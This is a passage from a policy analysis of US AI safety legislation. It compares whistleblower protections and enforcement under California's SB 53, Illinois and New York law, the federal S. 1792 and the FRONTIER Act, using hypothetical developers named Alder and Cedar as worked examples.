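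### How state attorneys general would join in

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules as well. Rep. Lori Trahan's office called the same idea in the June draft "cooperative federalism" and compared it to the federal children's online privacy law, which states can also enforce.

A state attorney general would first have to opt in, separately for developers' incident and risk reports and for verifiers' assessments and referrals. California would need both opt-ins to enforce all the main duties. An attorney general who had opted in could also challenge a redaction in a published assessment, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the challenge.

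If California had opted in and wanted to sue Alder over the late incident report, its attorney general would normally have to send the complaint to the U.S. attorney general and the Under Secretary before filing it. If that wasn't feasible, California's attorney general could notify them at the time of filing. California could then seek the same penalties and injunctions as the federal government.

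A suit by the U.S. attorney general would take priority, however. California could not sue Alder over the violation while a federal case over it was pending. If California sued first, the court would have to pause its case once the federal government sued. California could resume its case if a court dismissed the federal one without a binding decision on the merits.

This prevents Alder from defending two cases over the same late report, but it would also let an administration friendly to Alder take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply. If a federal court entered a final judgment with a $100,000 penalty, California's claim for $30 million would probably be over. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the U.S. attorney general 60 days to sue after the state gives notice, and letting the state's case continue after that.

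State enforcement also depends on the Under Secretary writing rules that let state attorneys general opt in, but the bill provides only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. An Under Secretary who didn't want state officials involved could decline to do so, and a state that sued without those rules would first have to persuade a court that it had opted in. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would fix this.

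## Whistleblower protection under existing law and SB 53

An attorney general can sue only over violations the office knows about, and SB 53 gives California few ways to find them. The law requires no audits, and the state doesn't automatically receive the test results behind a company's model reports. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because it could compare two public documents. If Alder falsely stated in its model report that biologists had tested a model, the report would still match the framework, and only people who knew about the testing could tell that the statement was false.

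In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, California's expert working group wrote that AI labs have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. The group compared the problem to the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Lab employees also have much of the information about their companies' models, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report what they know. Brookings describes this protection as a way to get early warnings from the companies closest to the frontier.

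### Dangerous but legal

The working group found that many older whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions protect people who report that someone broke the law. It pointed out that a company can create an obvious risk without doing anything illegal, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report shareholder fraud, certain other federal fraud crimes or violations of securities rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held in 2024, so the act gave their staff little protection. Even at a listed company, an engineer worried about nerve agents would have to connect the danger to a fraud, such as a false statement to investors, to be protected.

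A 2011 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule prohibits anyone, including private companies, from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation. The prohibition covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop them. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people aren't liable under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do it only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing them.

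California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is broader than these laws because it covers violations of any state or federal law. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation and report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with it. But if Alder had skipped a promised safety test in 2024, an employee would usually have had no violation to report, because no California law required Alder to keep that promise.

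The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the legislature that existing law was enough. In their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they argued that protecting only reports of illegal acts sets a clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", which overstates the scope of an act about fraud.

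Federal law already protects federal employees who report dangers to public health or safety, and New York law does the same for private employees. Courts and employers therefore have some experience with this vaguer test, though the concern about its clarity is fair.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

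Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Later that month, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

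- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Senator Grassley, who introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year, pressed Altman for answers.

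California first tried to address this in law with SB 1047, which would have let employees report violations to the state's Labor Commissioner or attorney general, but the bill was vetoed. SB 53 later met some of the letter's requests. It requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting to government. But it doesn't prohibit a company from asking a departing employee not to criticize it in public, or protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

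### Who counts as a covered employee

The employee provisions of California's SB 53 apply to every frontier developer, including small ones like Cedar. The enacted text protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Someone who tests whether models can provide information about weapons clearly qualifies, and a security engineer who protects the model weights probably does too. A communications manager who edits the model report probably doesn't, even though she might be the first to notice that someone had deleted a bad result.

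SB 53's job requirement mainly excludes employees who have good evidence but don't work on safety. The argument for the requirement is that safety staff can usually judge a test result better than their colleagues can, and that protecting fewer people means fewer leaks of trade secrets over a misunderstanding. But SB 53 already excludes badly informed reports by separately requiring reasonable cause for the employee's belief.

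An earlier version of SB 53 also covered contractors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in September 2025 removed them to address opponents' concerns, which it doesn't specify. The committee warned that the change left auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection.

That result is awkward for a law that requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators. Those evaluators see the test results, and a developer can often stop using them more easily than it can fire an employee.

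### What employees may report, and to whom

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules. The employee can also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. This second provision fills the gap in older law because it applies even if the developer has done nothing illegal.

The danger must still meet SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee who believed a chatbot would drive ten vulnerable users to suicide could not rely on this ground. General unease about powerful AI would not qualify either, because it isn't specific enough.

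SB 53 protects an employee's report even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable when she made the report. For example, it would protect an evaluator who reported her reasonable belief that a model gave expert-level help with a nerve agent in 40 of 50 trials, even if a later review traced those scores to a software bug.

The employee provisions are broader than the disclosure rules in one way, because they refer to foundation models rather than just frontier models. An evaluator at Alder could report a danger from a general-purpose model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation, even though Alder's framework doesn't have to cover that model.

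The California Legislature protects reports to only four kinds of recipient:

- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Lawmakers and outside researchers are not on the list. Neither is California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers send their incident reports there.

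A company lawyer may not qualify as a recipient either, because she is usually neither the evaluator's boss nor a covered employee. SB 53 therefore might not protect an evaluator who took a hidden test result to Alder's legal department, as many people would. The general statute would protect the evaluator if she was reporting a violation, because it covers reports to any colleague with authority to investigate. It would not protect her if the danger was lawful. The legislature could fix this by deleting the word "covered" from the last item.

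Employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. State law requires the office to keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The attorney general may then share the report with other officials, as with incident reports. SB 53 requires the office to consider risks such as the exposure of trade secrets before sharing a report, but it doesn't mention the risk of identifying the employee. It should, because a report that circulates among several agencies could easily reveal who wrote it.

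### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report the same dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, so the system has to let the company reply to anonymous reports. The company must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in the report.

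These intervals are long for a company that releases models quickly. If an evaluator reported on 5 January that Alder was about to release a dangerous model, her first update might come in early February, and the directors might not see the report until the end of March. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing the investigation and doesn't require Alder to delay the release.

Anonymity also offers less protection when few people know the facts. If only four people saw the test result, their manager could probably guess which of them reported it. The rule that keeps reports from the accused covers only officers and directors, so SB 53 doesn't expressly stop Alder from showing the report to an accused team leader.

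Smaller developers don't have to provide an anonymous channel, but like large ones, they must tell covered employees about their rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or an annual written notice that employees acknowledge.

### If the company retaliates

Suppose Alder fires the evaluator a month after her report and blames missed deadlines. She must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the firing, though it need not be the only one. Alder must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. An email complaining about her missed deadlines would help Alder if it was written before the report, but not much if it was written the day after.

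The fired employee could also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one returning her to her job. She would need to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court would have to consider whether the firing might frighten other employees into silence. An appeal would not suspend the order. A temporary order could matter more than a final judgment, because a case can take years and AI company employees often receive much of their pay in equity that they lose if they leave early.

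If she won, the court could make Alder pay her attorney's fees. The employee provisions don't list back pay or damages, so she would probably claim those under other California law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53's civil penalty doesn't cover retaliation, so the attorney general couldn't use it to punish Alder for firing her.

California's general statute already had the same burden of proof and allowed attorney's fees, so SB 53's new protections add fairly little for people who report illegal conduct, beyond the notices and the anonymous channel. The bill's disclosure rules may help them more, because a large developer now breaks state law when it violates its own framework, and any of its California employees can report the violation under the general statute. The Legislature expressly preserved that right for employees outside the covered group.

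### Illinois and New York

Illinois copied most of California's approach, including the limit to covered employees, the two grounds for a report and the anonymous channel. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency, which receives incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the employee provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework duties. During 2027, an Illinois employee will be able to report a catastrophic danger, but will not yet be able to report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of the state's AI law.

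Illinois left out California's rules on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary orders. The AI law's main civil penalties don't cover retaliation, and the law states that it creates no private right to sue. An employee whom Alder fired would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 amended the Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations of the AI law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, which should help employees outside safety teams.

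New York's AI law appears to have no employee protections. None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions employees. A summary in the National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation, but the summary uses terms from before the final amendments, such as "critical harm". An earlier version of the bill protected employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

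New York's general whistleblower statute may make up for this. Section 740 of the state's labor law dates from 1984, and the legislature broadened it in 2021. Employees used to have to prove an actual violation that also endangered the public. According to the Central New York Business Journal, they now need only a reasonable belief that there is a violation or a danger. The sponsor, State Senator Jessica Ramos, said the change also covered independent contractors.

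Employees in New York normally have to report a problem to their employer before they go to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, such as when an employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows about the problem and won't correct it. Employees have two years to sue.

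### Three people who saw the same result

Suppose a test shows that a new model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and a manager hides the result. Three people each report this to the state attorney general: the safety evaluator who ran the test, an engineer who maintains the company's servers and came across the result, and a freelance red-teamer, hired directly by the company, who helped design the test. The company then fires the two employees and cancels the freelancer's contract.

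Alder, in California, releases the model with a report stating that its tests found no serious risk. That false statement violates SB 53, so the evaluator can rely on both of the law's grounds and on the general statute. The engineer isn't a covered employee, but the general statute protects her because she reported a violation. The contractor can call the hotline, and the federal trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report, but neither the hotline nor the immunity prevents Alder from canceling the contract.

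The outcome is different at Cedar, which is too small to be required to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk tests. Cedar can legally leave the result out of its model report as long as it says nothing misleading about the risk. The evaluator can still rely on the danger ground. The engineer probably has no protection, unless she reasonably but mistakenly believed that Cedar had to publish the result. The contractor has no protection under either California law.

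If Cedar's team worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect all three, because it covers dangers to public health or safety and isn't limited to safety staff. They might not have to tell Cedar first, since the manager who hid the result already knew about it.

| Person | Alder in California, false report | Cedar in California, no mention of the test | Cedar in New York, no mention of the test |
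|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected by SB 53 and the general statute | Protected by SB 53 | Probably protected by section 740 |
| Engineer | Protected by the general statute | Probably unprotected | Probably protected by section 740 |
| Contractor | Unprotected against losing the contract | Unprotected | Probably protected by section 740 |

New York would therefore probably protect more of the people who work for frontier developers than California would, even though New York's AI law doesn't seem to mention employees and SB 53 has special rules for them. California could close this gap by extending SB 53's protection for reporting dangers to everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress would also cover contractors.

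### Use since January 2026

SB 53's employee provisions have applied since 1 January 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell how often people use them. A report to a supervisor usually stays inside the company. A report to the attorney general is exempt from the state's public records law, and if it leads to a correction, the only visible result may be a revised document. A retaliation lawsuit would normally be public, but it would reveal only a case in which the law hadn't deterred the employer from retaliating.

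The first official information about employee reports will come from the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, with the information anonymized and combined. The summary can't include anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, so it may be brief if only a few people have come forward.

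A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies are keeping their promises or that employees are afraid to speak. The number of reports made through companies' internal channels would help distinguish the two, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose it.

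## Whistleblower protection in the federal bills

SB 53 doesn't protect a contractor or an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger when no law has been broken. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress would protect both. It would apply in every state and to employers of any size, including those that only use AI, regardless of their revenue or how much computation they use.

### What a worker could report

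The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, protects people who report what they reasonably believe is an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". If an engineer found the weights of Alder's newest model on a server with a shared password, she could report the lapse before anyone stole them. Under the bill, whether technology is state of the art depends on when the lapse occurs. The same lapse might not count if the server held only a three-year-old model, even one that could still help someone make a weapon.

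An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not break any law and can be far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold. A pharmacist could use this second ground if she warned that her hospital's dosing model was making errors and her managers ignored her.

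The bill's term "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors, so the hospital might claim that its dosing model is part of an ordinary records program. That defense should fail because the bill's definition of AI separately includes machine learning techniques.

Breaches of state law don't count as AI violations. If Alder published a false model report, it would violate SB 53, but an employee who told the U.S. attorney general would be protected only if they suspected a federal offense, such as fraud, or based the report on the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want Congress to extend it to violations of state AI laws. That makes sense while every frontier safety law in force is a state law.

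Gitau and colleagues object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for three decades under the law for federal employees. But according to Gitau and colleagues, no federal whistleblower law also makes protection depend on whether the employer responded appropriately. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could point to any cosmetic measure as its response. They slightly overstate the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both points.

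The wording also creates a timing problem. Suppose Alder's evaluator discovers that a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, tells her manager and is fired the same day. Alder could argue that she hadn't reported a failure, because it hadn't yet had time to respond when she spoke. A judge might well reject that argument, but the bill should clearly protect the first person to raise an alarm. Deleting the reference to a response would solve the problem.

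The bill would still improve on current law in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider an employee who spotted the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body, and say it is unclear whether existing law would protect her. Under S. 1792, she would have a good claim if she reasonably believed that the agents could attack outside systems and that OpenAI was ignoring the signs. SB 53 would require her to foresee a catastrophe, and this attack was not one.

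### Who could report, and to whom

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could go to:

- the attorney general or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor;
- anyone else working for the employer who they reasonably believe can investigate or deal with the problem.

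The last item would normally include a company lawyer, who may not be a valid recipient under SB 53. The federal bill also protects people who testify or assist in a federal investigation.

Whether a report to California's attorney general would qualify is less clear, but it probably would, because the bill doesn't limit "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal ones. Gitau and colleagues still want Congress to list state regulators and attorneys general expressly, which would be safer for whistleblowers whose jobs depend on being protected.

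To see the differences, suppose a manager at Cedar, the invented startup too small to have to publish its catastrophic risk tests, hides a test result on nerve agents. Cedar has broken no law, but four people each report it to the U.S. attorney general. The table shows whether each person would be protected against retaliation by Cedar.

| Person | SB 53 | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
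| Safety evaluator | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Engineer on another team | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Freelance red-teamer hired by Cedar | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Employee of an outside testing firm | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The June draft does badly here because its protection depends on a violation of federal law.

S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, and Cedar pays the testing firm, not the firm's employee. The firm couldn't fire her for reporting the result, but Cedar could probably cut off her access to its models. Staff at the auditors and licensed verifiers that the FRONTIER Act requires could face the same problem. An academic who tests a model without pay has no employer under S. 1792.

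Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. This is a good boundary because it includes people the developer has chosen to trust and excludes hackers who break in. Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access. A developer could still end a tester's access for that reason, as long as it wasn't a pretext for punishing the tester for making a report.

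Unlike S. 1792, SB 53 requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, notice to employees about their rights and monthly updates on an investigation. S. 1792 also doesn't require any agency to investigate a report or keep the worker's name confidential.

### From a firing to federal court

Suppose S. 1792 is in force and Alder fires the evaluator on 1 March 2027 because of her report. Her case could go like this:

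1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department on 15 March. The department follows the procedure in a federal whistleblower law for the aviation industry, and everyone she names in the complaint receives notice of it.
2. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, by 11 September, she can sue in federal district court, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can have a jury.
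3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes reasonable attorneys' fees. The department or court can add other remedies.

A fired whistleblower would have to show only that her report was a contributing factor in the firing, as under SB 53. However, the bill expressly applies the aviation law's burdens of proof only to the Labor Department complaint. It provides a jury trial and a time limit for lawsuits but doesn't mention the burden of proof, so her employer could argue for a tougher test in court. Congress should copy the sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that applies the same burdens to both complaints and lawsuits.

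The time limit is also badly written. The evaluator may not sue more than six years after the firing "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. If she understood on 1 March 2027 why Alder had fired her, a literal reading gives her until 1 March 2030. Gitau and colleagues think the later deadline applies, which would give her until 1 March 2033. They are probably right, because the bill also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if the six-year limit always applied. Adding "whichever is later" would remove the ambiguity.

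Neither period applies to the initial complaint, which has its own deadline under the aviation procedure. A worker can sue only after filing that complaint, so missing the deadline could end her case in the first year.

The hardest part of a retaliation case is often proving why the employer fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule from California's SB 497, under which a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. The employer could still prove otherwise, for example with complaints about the employee made before the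 report.

Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to keep workers in their jobs while a case continues, as SB 53 allows. S. 1792 doesn't mention temporary orders, but the aviation procedure it uses lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a full hearing. Speed matters most to employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country before their case is decided if they lose their jobs. Gitau and colleagues would let these workers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

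### How workers fared under Sarbanes-Oxley

S. 1792 would send cases to the Labor Department first, so its value depends partly on how the department handles them. The early record under Sarbanes-Oxley, which also starts with a Labor Department complaint, was poor. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases ended in dismissal, according to a 2010 statement by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that Gitau and colleagues cite.

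Many of those workers lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company, and the department read the law as covering only the parent's staff. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the law also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

The dismissal rate is limited evidence about S. 1792, because the figures are at least 16 years old and don't show how many workers reached a settlement. The bill also avoids the subsidiary problem, because it covers private companies. If Alder's engineers formally worked for a subsidiary, the bill would apply to that subsidiary as their employer.

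But the testing firm's employee is in much the same position as the workers who lost those early cases, because she knows about the problem but doesn't work for the AI developer. A court might follow *Lawson* and protect her anyway, though she could wait years for a ruling. Grassley, who wrote S. 1792, protested against the narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley, so he has good reason to settle the question in the bill's text.

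The right to go to court after 180 days limits the damage a slow department can do. It doesn't help much if the worker can't afford to wait or hire a lawyer, since the employer pays her legal fees only if she wins.

### Secrets and the press

S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", and it has no separate rule for trade secrets or classified information. This could weaken protection for reports of dangers that break no law, which are the reports that make the bill valuable. The federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If Cedar's evaluator gave a federal agency test data about a danger that broke no law, Cedar could argue that she had disclosed a trade secret without immunity, so her act wasn't lawful.

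The whistleblower could reasonably argue that Congress would be unlikely to protect reports of dangers that break no law while leaving most of the evidence for them unprotected. But she would be risking her savings on that argument. Congress could remove the risk by extending the trade-secret immunity to every report that the bill protects.

An evaluator who tests models for a defense agency might commit a crime by emailing classified results to a congressional office, even though the bill lists every member of Congress as a permitted recipient. The bill should direct reports containing classified material to an inspector general or a congressional committee that can lawfully receive them.

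The bill doesn't protect people who go to journalists, watchdog groups or the public. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) presents this limit as part of a reasonable balance, because an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors. The paper adds that the bill probably wouldn't protect reports about highly speculative future harms either.

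Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if internal or official reports had failed, if the worker reasonably believed such reports would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They concede that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The second condition is too easy to meet, since almost any frightened employee could honestly believe that her company would retaliate. The other two are more reasonable, especially if the worker has to leave out technical details that would help someone misuse the model.

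In practice, the right to tell any member of Congress gives workers some of the benefits of going public. If an agency ignored an employee's report, the employee could take it to any of the 535 voting members, and that member could hold a press conference about it.

### Contracts, equity and rewards

S. 1792 would bar companies from using a contract to waive a worker's rights under the bill or to make her go to arbitration first. That would weaken agreements like those OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, but only when a company tried to rely on them. A company could still write a confidentiality agreement that seemed to forbid all reporting, and an employee without a lawyer might believe it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report found that sweeping agreements discourage workers from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable.

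Under the SEC's rule on securities reports, imposing such an agreement is itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same approach for AI. This would be an easy improvement, because a company could comply by adding one clear sentence to its contracts.

S. 1792 leaves a bigger gap on equity. It would double "back pay" without defining the term, and courts disagree about whether back pay includes equity that an employee hasn't yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put an Anthropic engineer's median total pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

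An engineer on that pay, half of it in equity, would lose $1,114,000 if she were out of work for two years. If back pay means only cash, doubling it just replaces what she lost. If it includes equity, she gets $2,228,000. Either amount is less than an hour's revenue for Alder. Gitau and colleagues would specify that back pay includes equity and add a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, or $200 million for Alder. That maximum is high for one firing, but a court-ordered payment of $1 million won't deter a company of Alder's size by itself.

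The bill also doesn't pay people for useful reports. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programs would work better with financial rewards as well as legal protection. Their cases help explain why people speak up, but because they cover only whistleblowers, they can't show how many other people would have come forward for money.

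An SEC award comes out of the penalties that the report leads to. Reporting a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty to share, so S. 1792 would need another source of money to reward the reports that older laws do not cover. Rewards would fit the FRONTIER Act more easily. If Alder paid $30 million for hiding an incident, a 10% share would give the employee who exposed it $3 million, which in many cases would make up for a lost career.

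### The case for the bill, and the objections

Supporters mostly argue that employees see dangers first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a 2025 letter in which 22 groups wrote that insiders had exposed conduct that was often dangerous but not yet illegal. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had decided whether Napster was legal, newer services with slightly different technology had replaced it.

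They also call the bill minimally burdensome, since a company can comply by not retaliating. This is mostly right, because the bill wouldn't delay a product or require a safety test. But it covers nearly every employer that uses AI, and some workers who expect to lose their jobs will report an AI danger first to gain its protection. Employers with good records should win those cases, but they will have to pay to defend them.

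The California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that SB 53's danger test is vague applies more strongly to S. 1792, because the federal bill covers smaller dangers and many more workers. Courts are already familiar with most of the test, except for the language about an appropriate response, which both critics and supporters have reason to delete.

According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill faced little vocal opposition in mid-2025. In the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Bullock said he couldn't see it as a giveaway to industry and that "at most" it "doesn't go far enough". The delay in Congress therefore seems to be due more to the difficulty of passing any bill than to strong arguments against this one.

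### What Congress did with it

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025) lists Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz as the other sponsors. Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A June 2026 copy of *S. 1792* on LegisLetter, an unofficial tracker, still lists that referral as the latest formal action.

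The protection next appeared, in a weaker form, in the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a ban on retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay. DLA Piper lists Obernolte's whistleblower bill among those that the draft incorporates, but the only "AI violations" it describes are breaches of federal laws and regulations. The draft had apparently dropped the protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which was the main reason for a new law.

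The draft would at least have created more federal duties whose violation employees could report. An employee at Alder could have reported the company for breaking its published framework, because the draft made compliance a federal requirement. But the framework and audit sections would have expired after three years, while the whistleblower section apparently would not have. After that, workers would still have been protected but would have had far fewer violations to report.

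That same June, Grassley and Coons introduced protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, though S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The defense bill had not passed by early December, and it is unclear whether the amendment survived the negotiations.

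The FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's whistleblower section. None of the nine sections in the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Trahan deals with retaliation. An unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), mentions a confidential way to report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, but confidentiality doesn't protect an employee from being fired if her manager works out who sent the report.

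Obernolte may have left the section out because he already had a separate whistleblower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, while the FRONTIER Act went to two other committees. Adding employment rules to the FRONTIER Act could have given a third committee jurisdiction over it. The separation still weakens the act, because a government that receives short incident reports and redacted frameworks needs insiders to reveal what those documents omit.

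| Text | Whistleblower protection | Latest known action |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Federal violations, legal dangers and security lapses | Attempt at unanimous consent, late September 2026 |
| H.R. 3460 | House companion to S. 1792 | Referred to committee, 15 May 2025 |
| Defense bill amendment | Nearly identical to S. 1792 | Introduced June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal violations only | Released as a draft, 4 June 2026 |
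| FRONTIER Act | None in the sponsor's summary | Referred to committees, 23 July 2026 |

The two separate bills are therefore still the clearest place for whistleblower protection. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

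Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act that month and could add whistleblower protection. If she does, she should start from H.R. 3460, because Cedar's evaluator would have nothing to report under the June draft's section.

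## Proposals that put preemption first

The federal bills described so far would all give AI companies new duties, but President Trump and his allies in Congress have put more effort into stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. None of the measures in this table would legally require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident, or bar it from firing a whistleblower.

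| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Federal safety duty for frontier developers | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcement | None | Senate removed it |
| H.R. 5388 | Temporary moratorium on certain laws | None described; the government would need a plan | Introduced |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | None | In force, with several steps late |
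| White House framework, March 2026 | Congress would bar states from regulating AI development | None | Recommendations only |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Some laws would count as conflicting with federal consumer law | None | Proposed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed by six companies |

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause included no federal safety rules to replace those laws. No state had a frontier safety law yet, but if the clause had become law with the rest of the bill on 4 July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035.

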